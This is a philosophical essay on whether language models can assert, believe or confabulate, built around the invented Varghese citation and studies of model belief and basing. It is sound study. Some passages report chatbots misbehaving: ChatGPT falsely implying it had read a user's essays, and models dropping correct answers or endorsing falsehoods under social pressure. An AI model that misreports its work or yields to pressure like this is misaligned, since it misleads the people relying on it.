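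The argument from slips is not decisive, because the person who says "rats" is still trying to tell someone something. Her slip shows that a speaker need not intend every word, but not that words keep their meaning when nobody intends anything. The comparison with a chess program gives better support. We can treat the program's output as chess moves even though the program does not intend to follow the rules, which raises the question of why asserting should be different. One reply is that someone who asserts something has to answer for it, while a chess player doesn't have to explain a move to anyone.

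### Could ChatGPT answer for it?

Reto Gubelmann argued in 2024 that language models cannot currently perform speech acts such as asserting and promising. Williams and Bayne report that he is among those who deny that models have the necessary intentions, and that he also stresses that they have no interests of their own. If he is right, ChatGPT's reply about *Varghese* was no more a claim than a sentence that ants happened to trace in the sand. ChatGPT would then fail Hirstein's first condition, and the others would not need to be examined.

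In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn say that an asserter must produce output whose function is to describe the world, and that those it deals with must be able to sanction it. A base model fails the first requirement because its output has only the function of being probable text, but further training can give a model the function of informing people. The second requirement is harder to meet. Williams and Bayne say that sanctions are possible only if listeners keep track of a speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Users do learn how far to trust a chatbot, and human ratings shape its behaviour during training, but Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that anything is bad for a current chatbot. They compare it to a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings, and that cleans and recalibrates itself after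 enough complaints. The thermometer responds to criticism, but it is implausible that it asserts the temperature or that the button punishes it.

*Varghese* fits this account well. Judge Castel could fine the lawyers, who had money and reputations to lose, but he could take nothing from ChatGPT. Still, requiring a speaker to have something to lose may be too strict. A dying man who has no further use for his reputation can surely assert that he hid his will in the piano. Butlin and Viebahn could answer that he is at least the kind of being for whom losing credibility can be bad. That may be so, but then it's less clear why having something to lose should matter to whether he made an assertion.

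Williams and Bayne take a middle position. They point out that informing people is plausibly part of what chatbots are for, and that chatbots seem to do different things with words at different times. Users object to an invented fact in an answer, but not in a short story they have asked for. Chatbots also defend, explain and retract what they have said, to some degree. Williams and Bayne compare them with a toddler who, asked what she did today, answers "zoo!". She may only half understand her words, and she has no reputation for accuracy to protect, yet she is on the way to asserting things. They call both her and chatbots proto-asserters. They answer the objection that chatbots have no intentions by citing experiments that found states inside language models corresponding to tasks, such as translating into Spanish. Researchers could start or interrupt a task by changing these states, so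 the states play part of the role of intentions.

A bare citation in reply to "show me more cases" is rather like "zoo!", because it has no verb and gets its force from the request. On this view, the citation of *Varghese* was less than a full claim. The philosophers Green and Michel, however, doubt that an utterance can be a speech act in part or to some degree.

Even if assertion comes in degrees, the behaviour that Williams and Bayne rely on may be a poor guide to it. Research that Stone and Stojnić cite found that chatbots often abandon correct answers when a user challenges them. ChatGPT told Guinzburg that it was reading "every word" of her essays. After she objected, it apologised and said that it had been unable to open one of them, falsely implying that it had read others. A retraction prompted by the user's displeasure rather than by evidence is a weak sign of commitment. Commitments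 should also last. Even if ChatGPT had admitted to Schwartz that *Varghese* was an invention, it could still have given the same citation to the next lawyer who asked, because in early 2023 it carried nothing over between conversations.

### Someone else's claim, or a character's

If ChatGPT could not be responsible for the claim, perhaps someone else could. Philip Nickel gives the example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour and is responsible for the request she makes. Green and Michel describe a police department whose computer system issues traffic fines. The department has implicitly endorsed whatever the system issues, so the notices count as the department's own.

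In the *Varghese* example, no one is in the father's position. OpenAI had taken no view on whether the case existed, and it would be odd to say that Schwartz was informing himself. He and LoDuca asserted that the case existed only later, when they put it before the court. Butlin and Viebahn also argue, and Williams and Bayne agree, that someone who reads out a script is only a mouthpiece, while a spokesperson who chooses her own words makes assertions herself, about what her employer thinks, and so needs the same abilities as any other asserter. ChatGPT had no script for *Varghese*, and calling it a spokesperson would bring back the question of whether it can assert. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* also rejects the proxy view, and argues that we must either deny that chatbots speak or broaden our idea of responsibility.

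Mallory (2023) proposes that people who talk to chatbots engage in make-believe. They treat the chatbot as a character who can speak, much as children treat a cardboard box as a fire engine. They can still learn from it, roughly as they learn from measuring devices and scientific models. Murray Shanahan has defended the related idea that the model plays a role, such as a helpful assistant. On either view, the character rather than the model asserts that *Varghese* exists.

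Invented citations are awkward for both views. When a lawyer in a novel cites a precedent, the precedent normally exists in the world of the novel, so the character is right. *Varghese* was a problem because no actual federal court had decided it. Mallory accepts that users need some way to apply claims from the game to daily life, and could say that the mistake arose at that step. But Schwartz was doing legal research and does not seem to have been playing a game. Williams and Bayne object that, on Mallory's view, a chatbot is not deeply different from a calculator, only a better prop.

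Magnus observes in *On trusting chatbots* that we can't tell from the make-believe account whether to believe what a chatbot produces. Magnus says more plainly that the user faces a claim that no author has asserted. This seems the safest description of *Varghese*. The words had a meaning, answered a question, and came from a product that people use for information, but nobody took responsibility for them until the lawyers did. Since Hirstein counts pointing and drawing as claims, his first condition may require no more than this. But the patients who pointed and drew were people, and a reader who thinks every claim needs a claimant will say that ChatGPT does not meet the condition.

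### Testing models with Moore's paradox

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although it could easily be true. The usual explanation is that a speaker who asserts that it is raining represents herself as believing it, which she then denies. Someone who merely reads the words aloud represents nothing about herself, so the absurdity disappears. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) used the paradox in *Assertion and Belief* to find out whether language models take account of what a speaker is doing with her words. They tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven open models from the Qwen, K2 and Gemma families, each with and without step-by-step reasoning.

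The researchers took 200 simple statements, such as "The side gate is closed", and gave each one three endings: "but I don't believe that" (Moore's sentences), "but that's okay" and "but it isn't". The models judged whether each sentence made sense as a sincere statement by someone called Robin, or rated it from 1 to 7. Overall, they accepted the "okay" sentences most often, Moore's sentences less often and the contradictions least often. People rank them in the same order. Rewording Moore's sentences or putting other material in the middle did not make any family of models accept them more often, so the models were not just reacting to a familiar string of words.

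In another version, a teacher asks each student to read aloud the sentence on a worksheet and add a comment. Robin's worksheet says "The side gate is closed", and Robin says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." The classroom might have made any sentence seem more acceptable, so the researchers also tried the "okay" sentence there, and a sentence in which Robin disbelieves something that is not on the worksheet. The share of "yes" answers changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

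| Robin's sentence in the classroom | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" | +53 | +40 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" | −4 | +10 |
| "The side gate is closed, but that's okay" | +6 | +15 |

The models evidently respond to the difference between asserting a sentence and reading it out. Zheng and colleagues then asked whether they do so by working out what a speaker in Robin's position would say. They described 12 situations that differed in the facts, in Robin's evidence and beliefs, and in what she was doing. In one task, the model rated how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences in a given situation. In another, it learned what she had said and rated how likely each situation was. A listener who reasons about the speaker should follow the rule

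P(situation | sentence) ∝ P(situation) × P(sentence | situation)

If Robin would never say the sentence in a given situation, the last term is zero, so a listener who hears the sentence should rule that situation out.

Most of the models broke this rule. Suppose Robin has checked the gate and it looked closed, but a feeling makes her believe that it is open. Haiku, the Gemma models and most of the Qwen models predicted that she would say the gate is not closed, and ruled out Moore's sentence. Their predictions followed the belief rule, under which Stella should have taught her class creationism. Yet when given Moore's sentence, the same models answered that the speaker might well be in this situation. With reasoning on, the models in each family accepted between 27 and 58 per cent of the situations they should have ruled out, compared with 2 to 34 per cent without reasoning.

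The models' written reasoning suggests how they reached their verdicts. When Moore's sentence appeared without context, 70 per cent of the reasoning texts named the paradox, or stated that sincere assertion implies belief, and then rejected the sentence. None of the texts in any setting worked from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she could properly assert. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers. They acknowledge that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. They report no human results for the paired speaker and listener tasks, and people might be inconsistent there too.

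All these questions were about Robin, not the models' own statements, so the study can't show whether models assert anything. A person can know the rules of chess without ever playing, and toddlers tell their parents about the zoo long before they could explain what is wrong with Moore's sentence. The classroom results do support Williams and Bayne's suggestion that chatbots have a partial grasp of the norms of assertion, though the mismatch between speaker and listener indicates that the grasp is patchy. A model might label "*Varghese* exists, but I don't believe that it does" absurd and still produce the first half without any corresponding belief. Testing whether the belief rule governs a model's own statements would require checking whether they depend on anything inside it that works like a belief.

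## Can a system without beliefs confabulate?

Hirstein's definition requires a confabulator to believe what she claims. This gives sceptics a short argument against using the word for machines:

1. Nobody confabulates that *p* without believing that *p*.
2. Language models have no beliefs.
3. Therefore language models do not confabulate.

Anyone who thinks language models can confabulate has to reject one of two premises, and both look reasonable. The first is that confabulators believe what they say, which distinguishes them from liars. The second is that models have no beliefs. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a default sceptical view that crediting models with beliefs is a category error that comes from treating them as people. A milder sceptic accepts talk of a chatbot's beliefs as a useful fiction.

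The conclusion may hold even if models have beliefs, because a model could believe many things without believing what it invents. To show that ChatGPT met Hirstein's belief condition, one would have to show that it believed *Varghese* was a real case, not just that it believed Paris was in France.

A common reason for denying that models have beliefs is that developers train them only to predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that a system's goal doesn't determine how the system reaches it. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants, and keeping track of the truth evidently helped. Keeping track of which sentences are true might likewise help a network predict text. Millière and Buckner call the sceptic's inference the "redescription fallacy", and add that later training gives models other goals.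 This reply shows that models could have beliefs, but whether they do depends on what a belief is.

### Belief as a pattern

Lederman and Mahowald (2024) describe interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. In a version that Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman gave in 2025, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it has them and is rational. Suppose a woman takes an umbrella, brings in the washing and cancels a picnic. If we could have predicted all this by supposing that she wants things dry and believes it will rain, then on this view she believes it will rain.

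Lederman and Mahowald stress that very simple creatures could meet this low standard and that it does not require consciousness. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, as summarised by Millière and Buckner, defend a related and particularly strong view. They argue that we regularly and literally describe chatbots as answering questions, and that only something with beliefs and intentions can answer a question. Our reasons for saying that chatbots answer questions are therefore also reasons for saying that they have beliefs. But everyday speech is weak evidence of beliefs when mental words are so convenient. For example, people say that a satnav thinks the car is in the river, though few of them would defend the remark.

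In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. To be extraverted is to be inclined to act, feel and think in certain ways, whatever goes on in the brain to produce those inclinations. Similarly, to believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be inclined to say so, refuse to wear them, feel revolted on seeing them, and think less of a friend's taste if the friend chooses them. On this view, a language model's strange construction does not prevent it from having beliefs.

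A language model's lack of an inner life may be a reason to deny that it has beliefs. Schwitzgebel counts feelings and conscious thoughts as part of the pattern that makes up a belief, so he concludes that something with no conscious experience could at best be an in-between believer. He thinks people will still want a word for the rest of the pattern, and suggests writing "belief" with an asterisk. A model would have the starred belief that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently said so when asked and often relied on it when it was relevant to something else. By this standard, DeepSeek-V3 did not even have a starred belief about Adam Kalai's birthday, because its answer kept changing.

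### Belief as an inner state

Other philosophers think that a belief is an inner state that represents something as true and guides the believer's actions. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) consider both inner representations and dispositions to act. According to Millière and Buckner, Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that models represent things, but think it is debatable whether these representations are beliefs, partly because a model's answers can change with the wording of the prompt.

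Herrmann and Levinstein recommend looking inside the network because the usual ways of finding out what people believe work badly on models. An experimenter can pay a person for accurate forecasts, but a model can't receive the money and might not care about it. But researchers can read and alter any number in the network. They often use a probe, a small separate program that estimates from part of the network's internal state whether the network treats a sentence as true. Herrmann and Levinstein count a state as belief-like to the extent that it meets four conditions.

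The first requirement is accuracy. On simple matters where the model ought to be right, the state should match the truth, because otherwise it could not help explain why the model does so well. Accuracy on such matters is not sufficient, however. Levinstein and Herrmann had earlier tested probes that other researchers had trained on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added sentences containing "not" to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had apparently learned to detect something that merely accompanied truth in the original sentences.

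Coherence requires the state to respect logic and to stay the same when a sentence is reworded. A network that represents "Paris is in France" as true should represent "Paris is not in France" as false. But other properties, such as being true and easy to look up, are also coherent, or nearly so. Uniformity requires the same method of reading the state to work for cities, numbers and people. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found some early evidence against this, since the direction corresponding to truth seemed to differ between positive and negative sentences about cities.

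The last condition is use, which means the network must rely on the state to produce its output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain, and then pushing its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that state.

Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may have no state that meets these conditions, in which case they think it would not be very helpful to talk about models' beliefs. The failures they report are from 2024 or earlier, and a probe that fails to find a belief doesn't prove that the model has none.

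The conditions also let us ask precisely whether an invented claim was sincere. When ChatGPT produced the citation of *Varghese*, its internal state might have represented the claim as true, as false, or done neither. It would have been sincere in the way that C was about his year with the aircraft only in the first case. In the second it would have been closer to a liar, and in the third it could have been neither sincere nor insincere.

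### The case that models represent no truths

Mácha (2026), in *Language Without Propositions*, argues that current models are generally in the third position. A proposition is the true or false claim that a sentence states. Mácha argues that models represent tokens and the relations between them but do not adequately represent propositions. They could therefore fail to tell truth from falsehood even if every sentence in their training text were true.

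Researchers tried to correct a single fact in a trained model, which had given "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia. After the change, the model gave Windhoek, but it was also less likely to name Moscow as the capital of Russia. If the network had stored each fact separately, correcting one should not have affected the other.

Mácha has a separate argument against interpretationism. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that we can make sense of what someone says only if we assume that most of it is true and consistent (the principle of charity). According to *Language Without Propositions*, models produce too many falsehoods for us to assume this about them. David Chalmers had pointed out that people give many wrong answers too, but Mácha thinks this comparison plays down a flaw in how models work.

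The argument from charity is now hard to sustain, because Claude Fable 5.2 is usually right even on Artificial Analysis's deliberately hard questions. Herrmann and Levinstein also point out that charity applies first to obvious matters. Someone interpreting an unknown language starts with sentences about whether it is raining, not sentences about monetary policy.

The Windhoek example is stronger evidence, but for a narrower conclusion. Mácha allows that networks represent simple propositions, each spread over a vast number of vectors, but objects that they do not keep these propositions independent. Entangled propositions are still stored, however, and people's memories also interfere with each other without anyone concluding that people believe nothing. Mácha's strongest claim is that truth and falsity cannot constrain what a model generates in the way factual discourse requires. If that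 were so, we should not expect a model's answers to different questions about the same fact to be consistent.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether such answers fit together. They supposed that a model has a single degree of belief in an uncertain event, a number *z* between 0 and 1, and checked how well *z* predicts what the model says and chooses.

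The study used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's profile and considered whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and considered whether a particular player was one. In the third, it read a description of a social science experiment and considered which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

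For each case, the researchers gave the model 16 prompts in separate runs. Three asked how likely the event was, with the answer given as a number, one of five probability ranges, or one of five descriptions from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision. One of these asked only what to do, for example whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 also specified the stakes, using thresholds of 5, 10, 20 and 33.3 per cent, each expressed in three ways that should lead to the same decision. For the 20 per cent threshold, the model was either told to screen if the probability of disease was at least 20 per cent, told that missing a case was four times as bad as screening a healthy patient, or offered a bet that won four points if the patient was ill and lost one if not. Someone who maximises the expected result should say yes to each when the probability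 is above 20 per cent.

Smolin and Wilder assumed that the chance of a "yes" to decision prompt *j* depends on *z* in this way:

logit Pr(yes to *j* | *z*) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(*z*)

The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds, so logit(*z*) = ln(*z*/(1 − *z*)). βⱼ must be positive, so a "yes" always becomes more likely as the degree of belief rises. A larger βⱼ makes the change from "no" to "yes" sharper. The two answers are equally likely when logit(*z*) equals −αⱼ/βⱼ, and the value of *z* at that point is the model's effective threshold. If the threshold is 20 per cent and βⱼ is 2, a model will say yes about 94 per cent of the time when its degree of belief is 0.5, and about 16 per cent of the time when it is 0.1. When the prompt asks for a number, the formula is different, and the answers scatter around *z*.

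The researchers fitted these numbers on some of the cases and tested them on cases they had held back. They inferred *z* from the model's three stated probabilities and used it to predict all 13 decisions, then inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the probabilities. One measure of success was the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, for which guessing would score 0.5. The most capable of the nine models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 in all three domains, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in their answers. Less capable models scored much lower. They became more likely to answer "yes" as *z* rose, but only weakly and erratically, whereas the most capable models came close to switching from "no" to "yes" at a fixed threshold.

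The gap widened when the researchers made prediction harder by fitting the formula on two domains and testing it on the third, or doing the same with the three ways of describing the stakes. The formula still accounted for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation for the strongest models, but it did significantly worse than before for weaker ones. How the stakes were described also affected weaker models, which often needed a higher probability to say yes to a bet than to an equivalent decision. These effects largely disappeared in the strongest models. For the best models, the single number they gave when asked for a probability had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all their other answers combined.

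Replacing *z* with two numbers did not improve the predictions. This counts against the idea that a model's answers come from unrelated habits, one for each type of prompt. It also counts against Mácha's view, at least for capable models, since they answer as though something in them tracked how likely a particular proposition was.

As Millière and Buckner report, Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street question any attempt to measure a model's degrees of belief. They argue that asking the model how confident it is, repeating a question and reading token probabilities are all unreliable, partly because the first two depend on random sampling. Smolin and Wilder avoid some of these problems by treating each answer as a noisy sign of *z* and combining many answers.

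Smolin and Wilder admit that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. A simple calculator that estimated the risk of kidney disease and compared it with a threshold would pass the medical part of the test perfectly. An interpretationist can reply that no such calculator could also play Werewolf, and that we should expect a believer to show one simple pattern across such different tasks. That reply won't persuade someone who thinks belief requires consciousness. The experiment also predicts only models' decisions, not the reasons they give, which may have little to do with those decisions.

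The findings are also limited as a guide to confabulation, because the model always had the relevant evidence, such as the patient's age and blood pressure history, and was never asked for a fact it had no information about. Researchers could, however, use the same method on inventions. They could take a court case that a model has made up and ask the model, in separate prompts, how likely the case is to exist, whether a lawyer should cite it, and whether to bet on a clerk's finding it. By the interpretationist's standard, the model would believe in the case if its answers all implied a high probability, but not if it cited the case and refused the bet.

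### Beliefs that give way

People do not drop most of their beliefs the moment someone objects. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, looked for beliefs in models that are especially hard to dislodge because so much else depends on them. They chose five statements: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is not flat, that evolution is true, that the Moon landings happened, and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. (They regard the last as less central than the others.)

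Sokol and colleagues tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026. A researcher asserted the opposite of one of the statements, and the model rejected the claim, often firmly. The researcher then put pressure on the model without offering any evidence about the statement. In different challenges, the researcher appealed to friendship and trust, told the model that it was only repeating its training data and so knew nothing, or used its earlier concessions against it. The model was counted as giving way if it endorsed the false statement or openly suspended judgement.

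Every model gave way under at least one line of persuasion. The older ones typically did so within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship were enough to make some agree that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. Several newer models withstood that sort of pressure but gave way to philosophical arguments. They first conceded that their confidence was only a product of training, and then that they therefore couldn't be sure of the particular fact.

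Sokol and colleagues looked for weak points, and their results give little indication of how weak those points are. They counted a model as failing if it gave way in any one of five runs, and they do not report how often that happened. They describe the dialogues both as a fixed series of 20 challenges and as adapted to the model's replies, so the number of turns is hard to interpret. They did not try the arguments on people, though some people might well agree to suspend judgement about arithmetic too. They told the models not to accept a claim just for the sake of argument and excluded replies that openly did so, but a model could have done this without saying so.

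Giving up a belief under pressure does not show that one never had it. The results are more useful for comparing models with patients, who tend to keep their stories when relatives contradict them. Sokol and colleagues note that people often confabulate excuses to avoid giving up a central belief. When the models gave way, they did the opposite, giving up a true statement because they had run out of replies. So if a model did believe something it had invented, it might hold that belief much more loosely than C held his.

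### A model, a conversation or a character

ChatGPT gave Schwartz the *Varghese* citation in one conversation, while the same model was answering many other people. If anything believed *Varghese* was a real case, it might have been the model, that one conversation, or the helpful assistant character the model was producing.

Smolin and Wilder tested whether a belief belongs to the model or to a single conversation. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, and then give five estimates of the probability from each piece. If the belief belonged only to the model, the estimates should not depend on which piece of reasoning they followed. But the choice of reasoning typically accounted for about half of the variation in the estimates for a case. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped to predict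 answers that followed another, though usually less well. So the model seems to start with a rough opinion about a case, which the conversation then changes.

Most invented facts are probably beliefs held only within a conversation. DeepSeek-V3 gave different dates for Kalai's birthday on separate attempts, but when Schwartz questioned whether the *Varghese* case was real, ChatGPT repeated that it existed. A belief can be short-lived, as with Bernecker's imagined patient, who believes the age he gives today even though he might give a different one tomorrow.

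Consistency within a conversation is weaker evidence of belief than consistency across separate ones. Once an invented case name appears in the text, a network that continues the text plausibly will tend to treat the case as real, just as a novelist keeps a character's eyes the same colour from one chapter to the next. We would have more reason to call the invention a belief if it also affected the network's advice or bets on matters where simply repeating it would not help.

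The third candidate is the character. If beliefs belong to characters, some of the failures that Sokol and colleagues found may not be changes of belief. After a user asked DeepSeek Reasoner to be vulnerable, it replied that there was nothing left to hide behind, "Just you and me", and that the Earth is flat. The reply reads like a line from a play, and another character may have replaced the assistant that had defended a round Earth, without any change in the model's information about the Earth. This explanation is hard to rule out from the words alone. It would also make invented citations hard to classify, because we would have to decide whether the assistant believed *Varghese* was real or the model had lapsed into writing a character who did.

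### Do patients believe their stories?

The sceptic's other premise is that confabulation requires belief. Patients' signs of sincerity are good evidence that they are not lying, but people who are not lying don't necessarily believe what they say.

In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel (2008) discusses people who sincerely say that all races are intellectually equal but often act as though they thought otherwise. He distinguishes the judgement a person makes in the moment from belief, which is a lasting pattern of inclinations. When the judgement is sincere but the pattern is mixed, the person is in between believing and not believing.

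Confabulating patients seem to vary in the same way, though Schwitzgebel does not discuss them. By almost any theory, the woman who packed her suitcase believed that nobody had fed her little boy. The case of the man who described a New York conference is less clear, because someone who really believed such a story would normally be more puzzled to be told he was mistaken. Many patients also never act on their confabulations.

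Patients who don't act on their confabulations may still believe them. A patient with severe amnesia may forget the story before they can act on it, and a patient on a hospital ward has little opportunity to act on a memory of last weekend. Schwitzgebel allows for such excuses, since a paralysed person can believe things without being able to act on them. Still, some standard confabulators are probably only in-between believers, and in Michaelian's milder form of confabulation the patient does not believe the false memory at all. If these are all confabulations, the premise that confabulation requires full belief is too strong.

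In the doubtful human cases, the patient still makes a sincere judgement, which is presumably a conscious event. A model may have the reverse, a fairly consistent pattern of answers and choices with no conscious judgement behind it. Both fall between having a belief and having none, but they lack different parts of what makes up a belief, so relaxing the belief requirement for patients does not automatically mean that models can confabulate.

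### Three answers

One answer keeps Hirstein's condition that confabulation requires belief. People who accept it and deny that models have beliefs need another description of what ChatGPT did. Mácha compares it to bullshit, Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without concern for whether it is true, but points out that a bullshitter understands the difference between truth and falsehood and could choose to respect it. He thinks a model has no concept of truth to disregard. Interpretationists can also accept Hirstein's condition, but Smolin and Wilder give them good reason to attribute some beliefs to capable models, so they have to ask whether the model believed each invention. On this approach, a birthday that changes with every attempt is not a confabulation, while an invented case that a model consistently relied on could be.

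Another answer treats confabulation as a functional kind, defined by what a process does, whatever carries it out. Clocks are a functional kind, since they can keep time with a pendulum or a crystal. The definition of confabulation might use Hirstein's two phases, producing a bad answer and failing to reject it. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false claim about Andrej Karpathy fits this definition fairly well if the familiar name switched off a refusal.

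The functional answer would let researchers compare patients and models without first settling what a belief is, but it risks including too much. A smoke alarm whose sensor has failed, and whose self-test doesn't detect the failure, has the same two faults, yet nobody would say that it confabulates. The answer must also exclude lying. A model that represented *Varghese* as invented and cited it anyway would not be confabulating, but we can say so only if we attribute to the model some state that represents things as true or false. A workable functional account therefore needs a state that functions much like a belief, though it can leave out consciousness.

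The remaining answer is that confabulation comes in degrees because belief does. Schwitzgebel's pattern can be more or less complete, and Herrmann and Levinstein say their conditions can also be met to different degrees. The more an ill-grounded claim guides what a speaker goes on to say and do, the closer it comes to a full confabulation. The woman with the suitcase is at the full end, and DeepSeek's three birthdays are near the other. *Varghese* is somewhere between them, but we can't say where because nobody tested what else ChatGPT would have done based on it.

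This third answer seems to fit the evidence best, since neither patients nor models divide neatly into believers and non-believers. But a single scale hides the difference between a patient who judges sincerely but does not act on the judgment and a model that answers consistently but may experience nothing. It also makes the word "confabulate" less informative at the lower end. Saying that DeepSeek-V3 confabulated a birthday would mean only that it gave a date with nothing to support it, and would imply nothing about its state of mind.

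## What would count as grounds for a machine's claim?

Hirstein's third condition for confabulation is that the thought behind the claim is ill-grounded. DeepSeek-V3's dates for Adam Kalai's birthday presumably meet this condition, since the model gave a different date on each attempt. It is harder to say what grounds the correct birthdays that models give for famous people.

A model's answer could be based on its training text, what the user typed, a document from a search engine, a result from another program such as a calculator, or reasoning it wrote out before answering. The model can have any of these available without basing its answer on it.

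### Having a reason and using it

In philosophy, the basing relation is the link between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) illustrates it with Arthur, who has two justified beliefs that together imply a third claim. He also believes that claim, but only because he hopes it is true. Arthur has excellent grounds for the claim, yet his belief in it is unjustified because he doesn't base it on them.

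A model can be in Arthur's position with respect to its training text. Suppose one document in that text gave a person's birthday, but training changed the network too little for it to reproduce the date. If asked for the birthday, the model will produce a date much as it would for someone the text never mentioned. Even when the network reproduces a fact, it usually has no record of which document the fact came from. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* points out that most people can't remember how they came to believe that tigers are native to Asia, though they seem justified in believing it. One explanation is that the belief is still based on the forgotten reason that first caused it. If so, a model's answer could be based on training text that the model can't identify.

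When the information is in the conversation, there is no doubt that the model has it, but it may still not use it properly. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) tested how language models' answers and confidence respond to different kinds of evidence. With true evidence that bore on the question, the models were confident and accurate. With conflicting evidence their responses were inconsistent, and with irrelevant evidence both confidence and accuracy fell. Irrelevant evidence should make no difference, because by definition

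P(claim | evidence) = P(claim)

So the irrelevant text influenced the answers without being a reason for them. Alvin Plantinga gives a human example. Someone unexpectedly sees Sylvia, is so rattled that he spills his tea on his leg, and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped to cause the belief but is not part of his reason for holding it. Irrelevant text may affect newer models less than it affected those of early 2025, but the example shows why influencing an answer is not enough to make a text a ground for it.

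When a model links to a retrieved document after a sentence, the link shows that the model had the document, but the sentence may still have come from the model's parameters. A calculator's result is easier to assess, because the calculator is reliable and we can check whether the model copied the figure correctly. But the model may have run the wrong calculation. If it added two numbers that it should have multiplied, the calculator gives it grounds for the sum but not for its answer to the user.

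Worked reasoning is the hardest case, because the model writes the supposed grounds itself. Keith Lehrer imagined a superstitious lawyer who believes that his client is innocent of a murder because of what he read in the cards. The lawyer then finds a complicated argument for the client's innocence and recognises that it is correct, but only his faith in the cards is strong enough to make him believe the conclusion. Lehrer thinks that the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge, while Alvin Goldman thinks it can't if faith in the cards alone produced the belief. Goldman's view seems better for models. If a model would have given the same answer after a bad argument, a good argument is no reason to trust the model more. A user who can follow the good argument may have grounds for the conclusion that the model lacks.

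### An experiment with explanations and actions

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tests whether models' explanations and successes go together. Claude Opus 4.5 repeatedly read a set of measurements, stated a hypothesis about what was limiting performance, chose a change, and saw the result. In one task, it tried to make small programs run faster by adding hints for the compiler, the software that turns source code into machine instructions. The measurements gave only rough signs of what the processor was doing. In the other task, it tried to improve the training of a small image-recognition network, and the measurements directly showed the errors and the size of each adjustment.

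| Task | Changes that improved the result | Hypotheses that matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 72% | 41% |
| Training a network | 60% | 90% |

In one program, the model hypothesized that its hints would reduce cache misses, which occur when data the processor needs is not in its fast memory. The program ran up to 1.3 per cent faster, but the rate of misses stayed at about 22.2 per cent, so the gain must have come from something else. In the other task, the model correctly attributed the network's instability to a change of training method, but its remedy failed, and the network's error score rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

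Chacón Sartori distinguishes coherence (the reasoning is consistent) from grounding (it tracks what is happening) and basing (the action comes from the explanation). The model's reasoning was coherent in both tasks, so a reader could not have told from the reasoning alone when it was wrong. This is a good argument against coherentism, the theory that beliefs are justified if they fit together. However, he measures grounding by whether the predicted changes occurred, which makes it closer to being right than to having grounds.

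Chacón Sartori also concludes that the outputs of language models systematically lack proper basing, but the figures do not show this. An engineer may act on a mistaken theory and succeed by luck, or make a correct diagnosis and choose the wrong remedy. In both cases her action is based on her explanation. To find out whether the model's actions were based on its explanations, someone would have to change the explanations and see whether the actions changed. The success rates may also depend heavily on the set-up. In a further test on the programs, which varied how many earlier results the model could see, the average success rate never rose above 33 per cent. Chacón Sartori accepts that two tasks can establish only that a model's success may not match its explanation, not how often this happens.

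Written reasoning does sometimes make a difference, as it did to the models' estimates in Smolin and Wilder's experiment.

### Would the answer have changed?

Bernecker's test for genuine memory is whether the apparent memory would have been different if the past representation had been different. Researchers can apply this test to a model by changing almost anything in its past and running it again, which they can't do with a patient.

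Suppose a document in the conversation gives a woman's birthday as 3 May. A researcher asks the model for the date several times, since sampling may vary the answer, then changes the date in the document to 9 August and asks again. If the answers change to 9 August, they depend on the document, but if they stay at 3 May or scatter over the year, they come from somewhere else. To test whether answers depend on training text, the researcher could train two copies of a small model on texts that differ only in that date. The same test is possible in principle with a large model, but it would be extremely expensive.

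The test is stricter than asking whether a source contributed to an answer. Bernecker's Jane fails it because her depression would have made her remember any meeting as unfriendly. A legal research program would have a similar defect if it reported that every decision it retrieved supported the client. Some of these reports would be true, and each might take its names and quotations from the decision itself. But the program would report support whatever the court had held, so its claim of support would not be based on the decision, even when true.

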